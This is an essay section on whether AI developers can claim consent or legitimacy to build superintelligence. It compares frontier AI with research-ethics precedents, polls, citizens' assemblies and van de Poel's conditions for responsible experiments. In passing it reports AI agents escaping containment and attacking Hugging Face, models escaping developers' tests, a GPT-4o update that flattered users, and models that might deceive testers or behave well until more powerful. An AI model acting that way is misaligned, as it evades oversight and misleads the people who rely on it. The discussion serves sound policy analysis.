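Implied consent, in Wong's sense, means inferring that people who accept a certain level of risk from one technology also accept that level from another. To apply this to superintelligence, a planner would need a technology that people had accepted even though it might kill everyone. Nuclear weapons come closest, but hardly anyone was asked about them. Wong adds that this method hands the decision to the experts who draw the inference.

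Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, for instance if they were fully rational. It is the easiest kind of consent to obtain, because nobody has to ask anyone. But if the decision is right because of the values built into those conditions, the imaginary agreement seems to add nothing. People may also reject the conditions. Someone who wants to live for 1,000 years and someone who thinks a good life has to end will not easily agree on what a rational person would choose.

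Wong thinks the kind of consent people demand depends on how they believe democracy should work. Those who want citizens to take part directly tend to demand explicit consent, while those who favour elected representatives may be satisfied if citizens would accept the institutions. He therefore warns against calling a planetary project undemocratic merely because individuals can't opt out. His warning is fair as a point about legitimacy, but it is less persuasive about his other reason for consent, since a person whose life is at stake can object to the danger whatever system of government she prefers.

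*Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Jack Stilgoe, 2015) describes a trial that raised these questions before anyone had altered the climate. In 2011, British scientists on a project called SPICE planned to float a balloon on a kilometre-long hose and spray a few dozen litres of water, which would evaporate before reaching the ground. Everyone agreed the test was harmless, but the researchers had called it the country's first field test of a geoengineering technology, and it caused a furious argument. They eventually cancelled it, citing concerns about patents and the lack of rules.

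The SPICE team at first thought of the public as the people near the balloon. Their critics saw the balloon as a step towards cooling the planet, which would make the whole world the relevant public. Other scientists proposed limits below which experiments could go ahead freely, but SPICE would have been well under any of them.

A veto over superintelligence would run into the same difficulty. If it covers every step towards superintelligence, any one person on Earth can stop a student's harmless experiment with a small model. If it covers only the last step, the refusal may come too late, especially since nobody may recognise that step in advance.

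Stilgoe proposes "collective experimentation", where researchers open up the purpose and design of an experiment to other people instead of only assessing its direct risks. This would address Hansson's complaint about finished proposals better than a veto does, but someone who still objected at the end could be overruled.

The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) reports that, since SPICE, Britain has authorised outdoor geoengineering experiments and start-ups have begun selling credits for lifting sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere in balloons. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight of the research, which again is less than a veto.

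Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) go further in *Earned Consent* and argue that a refusal does not always count. They think people who withhold consent to solar geoengineering can be overruled if they are the main contributors to the emissions that made it necessary. This argument has some merit, because people who cause a harm are in a poor position to object to the side effects of the remedy.

But their principle doesn't remove the veto problem. Someone who has never owned a car or taken a flight could still refuse, and one such person is enough. The principle also does little to help AI companies. People who refuse superintelligence did not cause the diseases it might cure. If a company says that it must build a powerful system to protect everyone from its rivals' systems, the companies created that danger, so the principle would weaken the companies' objections, not Tomás's.

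### The taxi driver's question

Häggström compares Sam Altman's decision about whether to release GPT-5 with that of the taxi driver in his example, who asks the passengers before trying to jump the opening bridge. He finds three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. The passengers know that the risk is 1%, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. People could also gain or lose far more from AI. And Altman, unlike the driver, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

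The second difference is less one-sided than he suggests. A cure for cancer is worth far more than saving five minutes, and a passenger who would never jump the bridge to catch a train might jump it to reach a hospital. His case is stronger on the unknown risk. He believes the current risk of human extinction from AI is well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this, but thinks developers must prove before release that the risk is small. He doubts existing safety tests can do this, partly because a capable model might deceive its testers.

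OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence that the release was safe, since a release with a 2% risk of catastrophe would also have gone well 49 times out of 50.

Häggström starts with the thought that it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. He then accepts Hansson's argument that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that has made people so much richer, while any weaker rule would expose some people to risks they had not agreed to. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent is not well suited to projects on this scale.

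He thinks the companies would still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large" to proceed. They would need it even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because success would upend the labour market and transform every part of society. He asks for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it well. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

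In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much". He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also describes his earlier paper as insisting on the importance of informed consent, although that paper had found the medical version unsuitable. By Hansson's definition, a majority vote isn't informed consent. If 60% of the world's population agreed, about 3.3 billion people would not have consented.

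Still, a majority can say no, so its agreement has some meaning. Holly Lawford-Smith argues that a large representative sample could in principle give or withhold the world's permission for solar geoengineering, and her findings in Australia suggest that such a sample would refuse.

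## Permission without each person's consent

Ethics committees regularly let researchers study people who never agreed to it. If frontier AI met the conditions for one of these exceptions, its developers could accept the standards of medical research and claim to have met them without each person's consent. Permission could also come from collective authorisation, such as the majority consent that Häggström asks for.

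### Waivers for low-risk research

The main American exception is the Common Rule's general waiver. According to HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a review board may use it only after finding that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use it in any other form
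- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare
- the researchers will tell the subjects more afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means about as much risk as people face in daily life or in a routine medical check-up. Suppose the rule applied to a chatbot company that wanted to test whether shorter answers make people check facts more often. The risk is small, and the company could explain the study later. But it would struggle to show that it needed a waiver, because it could ask each user for consent on screen.

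A company releasing a frontier model couldn't practicably ask eight billion people for consent, but a chance of mass death isn't a minimal risk. The company might answer that once everybody uses AI, its dangers are part of daily life, but by that reasoning anyone could make a risk minimal by imposing it on the whole population.

If someone has refused broad consent to the storage and later use of her data or samples, the rule also bars a board from waiving her consent to that use, however harmless the study. People who were never asked don't have this protection.

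Another waiver in the same regulation has no minimal-risk condition. It covers research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve, if the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver. A state could use it to test whether a chatbot handles applications for food aid faster than staff do, without asking applicants for consent. This is presumably allowed because officials may change such a programme without each applicant's permission anyway. The waiver is the closest American research ethics comes to letting a government's approval replace the subject's. But the board must still find the risks reasonable, and the waiver does not cover a private company's next model, because that is not a public service programme.

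### Patients who cannot answer

A woman who reaches hospital unconscious after a car crash can't consent, and a treatment for her injuries may work only in the first hour. If doctors always had to wait for consent, they could never test such a treatment properly. A federal regulation therefore lets some trials of drugs and devices enrol patients like her. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) introduced it as a "narrow exception".

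eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists the full conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, and the experimental treatment must be needed before doctors could get consent from anyone legally authorized to decide for them. There must be no reasonable way to know in advance who will need it. Animal studies and other early evidence must suggest that the treatment could help these patients themselves, and the risks must be reasonable for people in their state.

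Before the trial starts, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and tell those communities about the plans, risks and expected benefits. The rule does not require the communities to agree, but some trials have given people a way to refuse. When American trauma centres tested a blood substitute called PolyHeme in the mid-2000s, residents who objected could wear a bracelet so that ambulance crews would leave them out.

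A developer might use Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient to argue that superintelligence fits this exception. The comparison works best for people who are already dying of something medicine can't treat. A healthy 20-year-old faces no emergency, and a treatment that might kill her tomorrow is not reasonable for her. Most of the public is also awake and able to answer, and the companies have had years to ask for consent.

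The emergency rule has a further safeguard that AI regulators could copy. A board that rejects one of these trials must give its reasons in writing. The sponsor must then send them to the US Food and Drug Administration and to any other board reviewing much the same trial. This prevents a sponsor from quietly trying one board after another until one approves.

### Trials on whole groups

Some interventions can't be given to one person at a time. Researchers might broadcast an anti-smoking campaign in ten towns but not in ten others, and compare how many people smoke. This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole groups at random. Residents and people driving through can't easily avoid the campaign.

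*The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) sets out 15 recommendations for such studies. It would let an ethics committee waive consent only if researchers show that the study is infeasible without a waiver and poses no more than minimal risk. The statement also says that randomising groups doesn't remove the need to ask individuals. If researchers can't ask people before exposing them to a television campaign, they may still have to ask before interviewing them about it.

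The trial can affect people who are not participants. If researchers teach doctors a new way of following the medical evidence, Weijer and colleagues do not count the doctors' patients as participants, as long as the researchers don't deal with the patients or collect private information that identifies them. Their reason is that each doctor still has a duty to act in her patients' interests. That reason doesn't apply well to AI. The farmer Tomás, who never uses AI, has no professional with a duty to act in his interests when a company releases its next model.

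Researchers have often asked a gatekeeper, such as a head teacher or a mayor, to speak for a group. Weijer and colleagues say that a gatekeeper should not consent on behalf of individuals. Unlike a medical proxy, who usually knows the patient's values well and decides because the patient can't, a mayor hardly knows most of the town's residents, and most of them can decide for themselves. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, a background paper for the recommendations, also argues for limiting what gatekeepers may do.

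A gatekeeper can still give permission for the group to take part, and researchers should get it when a trial may substantially affect the group's interests. This permission counts only if the gatekeeper's position gives him authority over the decision and the group's members accept that authority. An elected government would often qualify within its own borders, but it could not give permission for another country. It could let an AI company include its own country in a trial, though the company would still need each participant's consent unless the risk was minimal.

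The medical challenge study, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or drug, is a more helpful precedent for developers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rules for these studies. The volunteers have to consent, but their neighbours don't, even though the infection could spread to them. The researchers must stop the pathogen from spreading and warn the volunteers about the risk to others, and the more dangerous the study, the more they should involve the public. So people may run a project that could harm bystanders without asking each one, but only if they can contain it. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, which attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

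### A mosquito release in Burkina Faso

Researchers who release modified mosquitoes can't promise containment, and the rules for their work are less settled. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe to people who refuse, and to people who could be affected but are never asked for consent. The most common answer is to seek the agreement of the community as a whole.

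Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, has tried this in Burkina Faso. *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit* describes its long-term aim of releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive that would reduce the population of the species that carry malaria. It began with a far more limited release on 1 July 2019, of several thousand genetically modified males in Bana, a village in the west of the country. The males were sterile and had no gene drive, so the modification would disappear when they died. Nobody expected them to reduce malaria. The team wanted to learn how long they lived and how far they flew, and found that they died sooner and flew less far than their unmodified brothers.

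The national biosafety agency had authorised the release in 2018. The team had spent years explaining its work in the village, and had worked with linguists to find words for the science in Dioula, a local language. The village then agreed as a community, without a signed form from every resident. People whose homes the researchers entered to catch mosquitoes gave their own consent, because they were taking part directly. But the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, said that people in the area had not been properly informed or consulted.

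In August 2025 Target Malaria released another strain of modified mosquitoes, again without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. Within two weeks the government ordered the project to stop all its work in Burkina Faso. The biosafety agency had approved the first release under an elected government, but the government that ended the project had come to power in a coup. The country's people had no vote on either decision, and the villages could not overrule the government.

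The government could still stop the project because the modification could not spread. A gene drive might cross a border and keep spreading after the country that approved it had withdrawn its approval. Bana's agreement covered a few thousand sterile insects, and no village could give permission for a gene drive on behalf of a continent. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* reports that many parts of ethical engagement remain open to debate, and that the same questions arise for other area-wide measures.

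An AI company can ask a town about a data centre or a school about an AI tutor. It could also copy Target Malaria's early stages by starting with systems that can't do lasting damage. But its most dangerous models are more like the gene drive than the sterile males, because their effects could spread to everyone, so the company would have to ask everyone.

### Consent through representatives

When engineers can't identify everyone a project affects, Martin and Schinzinger, whom van de Poel quotes, proposed that consent is still valid if two conditions hold. Someone must have widely distributed the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. A group must also have consented as a proxy for many people of "like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk".

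Suppose a company plans a chemical plant near a town, and the people who live within a mile of it choose 25 neighbours to decide for them. This is much better than letting the mayor decide, because the 25 would breathe the same fumes. But van de Poel points out that Martin and Schinzinger don't make clear how the group should decide. If all 25 must agree, the veto problem returns on a smaller scale. If a majority is enough and the vote is 20 to 5, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He suggests it may instead be another way of respecting people's autonomy, which someone could defend on its own merits.

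He is right to keep the two apart. The neighbours who lost the vote took part in the decision and may have a duty to accept it, but they haven't agreed to the plant. A defender of majority rule can admit this.

Van de Poel adds that sometimes nobody has the necessary information about an experimental technology, so nobody can distribute it. Requiring that information may ask too much, since volunteers in first-in-human trials consent without knowing what a drug will do. Finding the group is harder for frontier AI. Almost any group would share the exposure to a global catastrophe, because everyone would be equally exposed. But an 80-year-old with heart disease and a healthy student have different interests in a faster cure, and 25 people could hardly represent both.

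Jukka Varelius, a Finnish philosopher, answers the veto objection differently. He thinks informed consent can work for groups, and that a veto is sometimes appropriate even there. Where it isn't, he thinks each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to her should not be able to keep others off it if they can survive only by using it.

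Suppose a reservoir would give 900 people slightly cheaper water but flood the homes of 100 others. In an ordinary vote, the reservoir would be approved by 900 to 100. If losing a home counted ten times as much as saving a little on water, the homeowners would have 1,000 units of influence to the others' 900, and the reservoir would be rejected. Varelius would also compensate people whose interests a project infringes. Someone might object that this would cost too much, or that people would take the money and then use the project anyway. Varelius leaves open how often that would happen, but argues that efficiency should not come before moral acceptability.

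This method suits some of the changes AI brings. It would give a translator more say than an investor over how quickly companies replace translators, and the translator could receive compensation. It helps less with catastrophic risk, because nearly everyone's life is at stake and the weights would be close to equal. The weights would also depend on the size of the danger, so people who disagree about the risk would disagree about how to count the votes. At MIRI's estimate, the fear of death outweighs almost everything else, but if the risk were one in a billion, a sick person's hope of a cure might count for more.

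A person's claim to her own life is presumably her strongest claim, so Varelius's reasoning could restore her veto over anything that might kill her. He allows that wars and natural disasters could make a difference. An AI company might argue that its race with a dangerous rival is a similar emergency, and the dispute would then be about whether the emergency is real rather than about consent.

### Who would vote

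If six of the ten patients on a ward vote to give everybody an experimental drug, the other four may still refuse it, because the majority has no authority over their bodies. Critics of collective authorisation raise the old worry about the tyranny of the majority. They say that a vote on superintelligence would be like the ward's vote on a larger scale, with the majority risking other people's lives along with its own.

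The ward could treat six patients and leave four alone, but nobody can build a superintelligence that endangers only the people who voted for it. The decision applies to everyone, so if 40% of the world can stop the project, the other 60% have to do without it. That is a reason to accept some kind of vote, but it doesn't show that a bare majority is enough. Many countries require more than a bare majority to change their constitutions, even though those changes can be reversed.

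The result of a vote also depends on the area it covers. In November 2016, Monroe County in Florida asked its voters about a trial of Oxitec's modified mosquitoes. About 58% of voters across the county were in favour, but about 65% were against in Key Haven, the neighbourhood where Oxitec planned to release them. The vote wasn't binding, and the releases that began in 2021 took place elsewhere in the Florida Keys. A company that wants to build superintelligence couldn't avoid local objections by moving the project, because the effects wouldn't be confined to one place.

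The obvious group to ask for permission to take a catastrophic risk is the whole world, but no institution represents it. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The smallest two thirds of member states have only about 8% of the world's population. Many of the governments that vote there were never elected, and most of the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding.

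In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly as an alternative. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, study a question together and then make recommendations.

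Getting a representative group is the easier part. A thousand people drawn at random from the world's population would include about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. If 60% of the world opposed superintelligence, the chance that most of the sample would favour it would be less than one in a billion. Some people would refuse to serve and some governments would interfere, but organisers could partly correct for this.

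It is harder for the assembly to gain the authority to speak for people than to reflect their views accurately. A woman in Lagos who has never heard of the assembly has not asked its Nigerian members to speak for her, even if they think exactly as she does. Lawford-Smith believes a sample could in principle give the world's permission. But the sample's authority would presumably have to be recognised by an earlier decision, and no world body has the authority to make that decision.

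Landemore and Tang partly avoid this difficulty, because they want the assembly to serve as a witness rather than to give consent. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. On this view, each would rather slow down than race, provided it could trust its rivals to slow down too. Inspectors could check whether they were slowing down, and the assembly would be a witness that every side could believe. It could do this without having the right to accept a risk of death for eight billion people.

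### What people say when someone asks them

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Like the declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

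Both conditions must be met, so an enthusiastic public could not license a system that scientists thought unsafe. Similarly, a review board can reject a study it considers too dangerous even if people volunteer for it. But the Statement doesn't explain whose support would count, how anyone would measure it, or how much would be enough.

Polls give some idea of how far the companies are from having that support. The largest is by the Pew Research Center. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, polled Americans, and YouGov polled people in the United Kingdom for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll and published it alongside its Statement.

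| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, early 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 34%, equally both 42%, more excited 16% (medians across countries) |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI quickly even with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, go quickly 9% |
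| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Should the law forbid developing AI that is smarter than humans? | In favour 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | Not until proven safe and controllable, or never 64%; fast and without regulation 5% |

(The table paraphrases the questions.) In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

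These polls are good evidence that few people want an unregulated race, but weaker evidence that people want a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had proved it safe, and the second group might be content with Bengio's licences. The British question came from a campaign, and respondents didn't have to weigh a ban against possible cures. Pew's question is more neutral, but it concerns AI in daily life, and a person can worry about chatbots in schools without having a view on superintelligence.

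Pew also asked people whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 37% the United States and 27% China. Neither of the two governments with the most power over frontier AI had the trust of most people in the survey.

Even an ideal poll would not amount to permission. A presidential candidate who leads every poll still doesn't take office until people have voted. Poll respondents say what they think without being told that their answers will decide anything, and the rest of the world's eight billion people haven't chosen them as representatives. A company that found 70% support for its next model would have learned something useful about public opinion, but no one would have authorised the model.

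Polls showing widespread opposition can still undermine any claim by the companies' defenders that people have silently accepted the AI race. The polls don't need to be binding to do this, just as a doctor doesn't need a signed form to conclude that a patient is unwilling.

Assemblies can show what people think after they have learned more about an issue. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to advise on AI in the European Union. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University organised a forum on chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After considering the question, most participants in each country thought a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers as long as people were informed. That standard is less strict than informed consent. But neither group had the power to stop a company from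 doing anything.

Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that AI companies could question hundreds of millions of people in the same week, and that the heads of these companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global debate. It is plausible that the companies could question that many people. But a company that asks whether its own product should exist has a stake in how the question is worded and answered. Medical researchers may not act as their own ethics committee because they have the same kind of conflict of interest. The companies could also easily miss people who don't use chatbots.

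*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes more limited tasks. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is little time to consult anyone, and could judge afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. The 60 Belgian residents could reasonably have done either task for Belgium.

### Whether governments have already said yes

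In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the writer Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of "a form of tyranny" for building the technology without any permission or consent from the people. Torres imagines the chief executive of a fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres argues that the authorities would rush to arrest him, yet AI executives predict worse outcomes from their own products and carry on working.

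In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes a similar complaint about the project to build human-level AI: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely quotes Amodei as saying that AI has to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Torres replies to such statements that someone who really valued democracy would be asking people now, before superintelligence exists.

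The best answer to Torres is that democratic governments have had plenty of chances to intervene. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in 2023, so a government can stop a product when it wants to. The EU has banned some uses of AI outright. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Governments have restricted parts of the technology but have mostly let frontier development continue. On this view, the companies are unlike a tyrant because they operate, as any business does, under laws that elected representatives chose not to change.

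This answer weakens the charge of tyranny more than the complaint about permission. When a regulator licenses a drug, officials have reviewed the evidence and decided to allow it. Congress has never made such a decision about a training run, because no federal law requires a licence for one. An activity is legal if no law forbids it, but a legislature that hasn't dealt with a question hasn't approved anything. It may be divided, busy or waiting for more information.

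Torres's example supports the view that governments matter. The fertiliser story is shocking mainly because the police do nothing, and Torres ends by urging readers to call their representatives, boycott AI and protest. Calling representatives makes sense only if they have the authority to end the race. That authority presumably includes some authority to allow the race, at least for their own citizens.

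In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. If Congress debated the bill at length and rejected it, AI companies could claim more support than they can when Congress does nothing, but they still wouldn't have clear permission. The magazine *Reason* argued that the ban would criminalize today's AI, and a member of Congress who agreed could vote against it while thinking superintelligence far too dangerous to build. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A vote on that ban would show more clearly what members are willing to allow.

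The American elections of November 2026 were not a verdict on catastrophic risk either. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates from both parties talked about AI, but they campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The newsletter *Transformer* judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did badly and those that favoured safety did well. Häggström had asked for elections in which AI risk was central and voters understood it. In these elections, AI was a newly prominent issue among many, and people could vote for a Democrat because of their electricity bills without expressing a view on extinction.

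*Transformer* also expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely after the new Congress takes over in January 2027, though it would still need President Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him. A bill to restrict AI, such as a ban on superintelligence, could therefore fail even though most of the people's representatives had voted for it, and it would be odd to treat that failure as their permission.

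Even a clear American decision would leave out most of the people at risk, because the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. American voters can, in a limited sense, authorise their government to accept dangers on their behalf, as voters in democracies routinely do. Tomás can't vote there. His own government can keep an American chatbot out of his country's hospitals, but it can't protect him from a catastrophe that begins in California.

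## Frontier AI measured against the conditions for a responsible experiment

Even if no AI developer can get consent from everyone at risk, critics could still object that developers are running the experiment badly. A doctor who is allowed to enrol unconscious patients without their consent still has to watch for side effects and stop if the drug is killing people. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology offer a detailed standard for judging that objection.

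### From three codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel started from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in bioethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. He then labelled each article of the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, and the Common Rule's criteria for approving a study with the principles behind it. Nearly every article fitted. Two articles also specified who had to carry out a duty, such as checking that a subject's consent was valid, so he added "responsibility" as a fifth label. He found nothing about justice in the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to atrocities and never revised.

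Next he adapted the rules to technology. He kept the duty to monitor risks almost unchanged. He replaced the demand for qualified experimenters with one for a clear division of responsibilities, because a new technology usually has no single experimenter. He also dropped the rule that benefits must outweigh risks, since nobody can measure either well while a technology is still experimental. Four conditions (10 to 13) replace informed consent. Three others (5 to 7) draw more on Popper, Collingridge and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky than on medicine.

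| Principle | Condition | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. First use other reasonable ways to learn about risks and benefits | Nuremberg |
| | 2. Monitor data and risks, and protect privacy | Common Rule, Helsinki |
| | 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| | 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable | All three codes |
| | 5. Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Popper |
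| | 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in | Collingridge |
| | 7. Do not undermine resilience | Wildavsky |
| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits | Nuremberg |
| | 9. Make clear who is responsible for each task, including stopping | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects | Consent rules in all three codes |
| | 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies | Consent rules, Helsinki's ethics committees |
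| | 12. Let subjects influence the experiment from start to finish | Consent rules in all three codes |
| | 13. Let subjects withdraw | Nuremberg, Helsinki |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, protect them more, or make sure they gain more | Common Rule, Helsinki |
| | 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly | Helsinki |
| | 16. Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it | Helsinki |

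### Testing, monitoring and scaling up

Frontier developers do much of what condition 1 requires by testing their models before release. But Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.

Monitoring improved in 2026. Anthropic now publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has also given outside evaluators, including SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China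 for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But these arrangements mostly cover dangerous models and accidents. None requires a company to track how chatbots affect courts, schools or people who never use them.

The record on containment is much worse. In 2026, models escaped from their developers' tests. A laboratory that let a pathogen escape would have failed condition 4 even if nobody fell ill. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing incidents, since regulators and rivals can't learn from an escape they never hear about.

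Under condition 5, developers should take steps small enough to learn from. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra fits this fairly well. It also suits condition 7, because it gave businesses time to repair their defences. But developers are taking the steps faster. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for this kind of acceleration, roughly two years' progress in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

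Faster development leaves less time to study each model. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models add to biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In a drug trial, this would be like giving patients the next drug before knowing what the last one had done.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a partial remedy, which is for developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait for now. That is long enough to notice a model that keeps breaking rules while it works, but probably not one that behaves well until it has more power.

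### Withdrawing a model

When a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can change or remove it for everyone at once. Within days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI began reversing it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order would not have worked if people abroad already had their own copies.

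Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer that later finds a dangerous flaw can take the file off its website, but existing copies will keep working, and the developer won't know what their owners do with them. Downloadable models therefore do badly on monitoring, stopping and reversibility. They do better on lock-in, because a hospital with its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier's prices or a foreign government's orders.

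A hosted model also stays under its developer's control only as long as nobody steals the weights. Anthropic has tightened its security to make theft harder. But when Anthropic (2026) explained its new safety policy in February, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that stopping the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". If a powerful state wanted a model badly enough, the developer might lose the ability to withdraw it.

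Lock-in can make a withdrawal impractical even when it is technically easy. Mollen warns that public institutions may start by testing a company's language model and end up embedding it in their work. They often pay only for access, so if the model causes harm, they can't repair it and can only decide whether and how to use it. Investors have also come to depend on AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a November 2026 share sale, the largest on record, and its new shareholders presumably want more models. Amodei anticipated this problem in a January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which called AI "such a glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain.

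### Benefits and responsibilities

Frontier AI easily meets condition 8, since it is reasonable to expect benefits in medicine and science. Amodei, a former biologist, says he joined the field to speed up the search for treatments. But the condition is so weak that nearly every product meets it. Van de Poel had good reason to drop the comparison of benefits with risks for technologies whose effects nobody can estimate, but without it, a small expected benefit could justify a large danger. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks, but the company making that comparison also profits from the models.

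Responsibilities are less clear. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These terms partly settle who should check what, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Until it does, a company can break its commitments under the accord without breaking the law.

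### What the public hears and decides

Anyone who looks can learn a good deal about frontier AI. Anthropic's prospectus and risk reports are public, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. These laws partly grew out of the companies' own voluntary policies, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promises to show each full risk report to at least 200 of its employees, but outsiders get a redacted version. Some secrecy is sensible, because a complete account of how to misuse a model would help criminals. Users also can't learn from a published risk report whether they are in a split test.

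No elected body has approved frontier AI as a project. The accord comes closest, because an elected president signed it, but he agreed to a method of supervision and didn't decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

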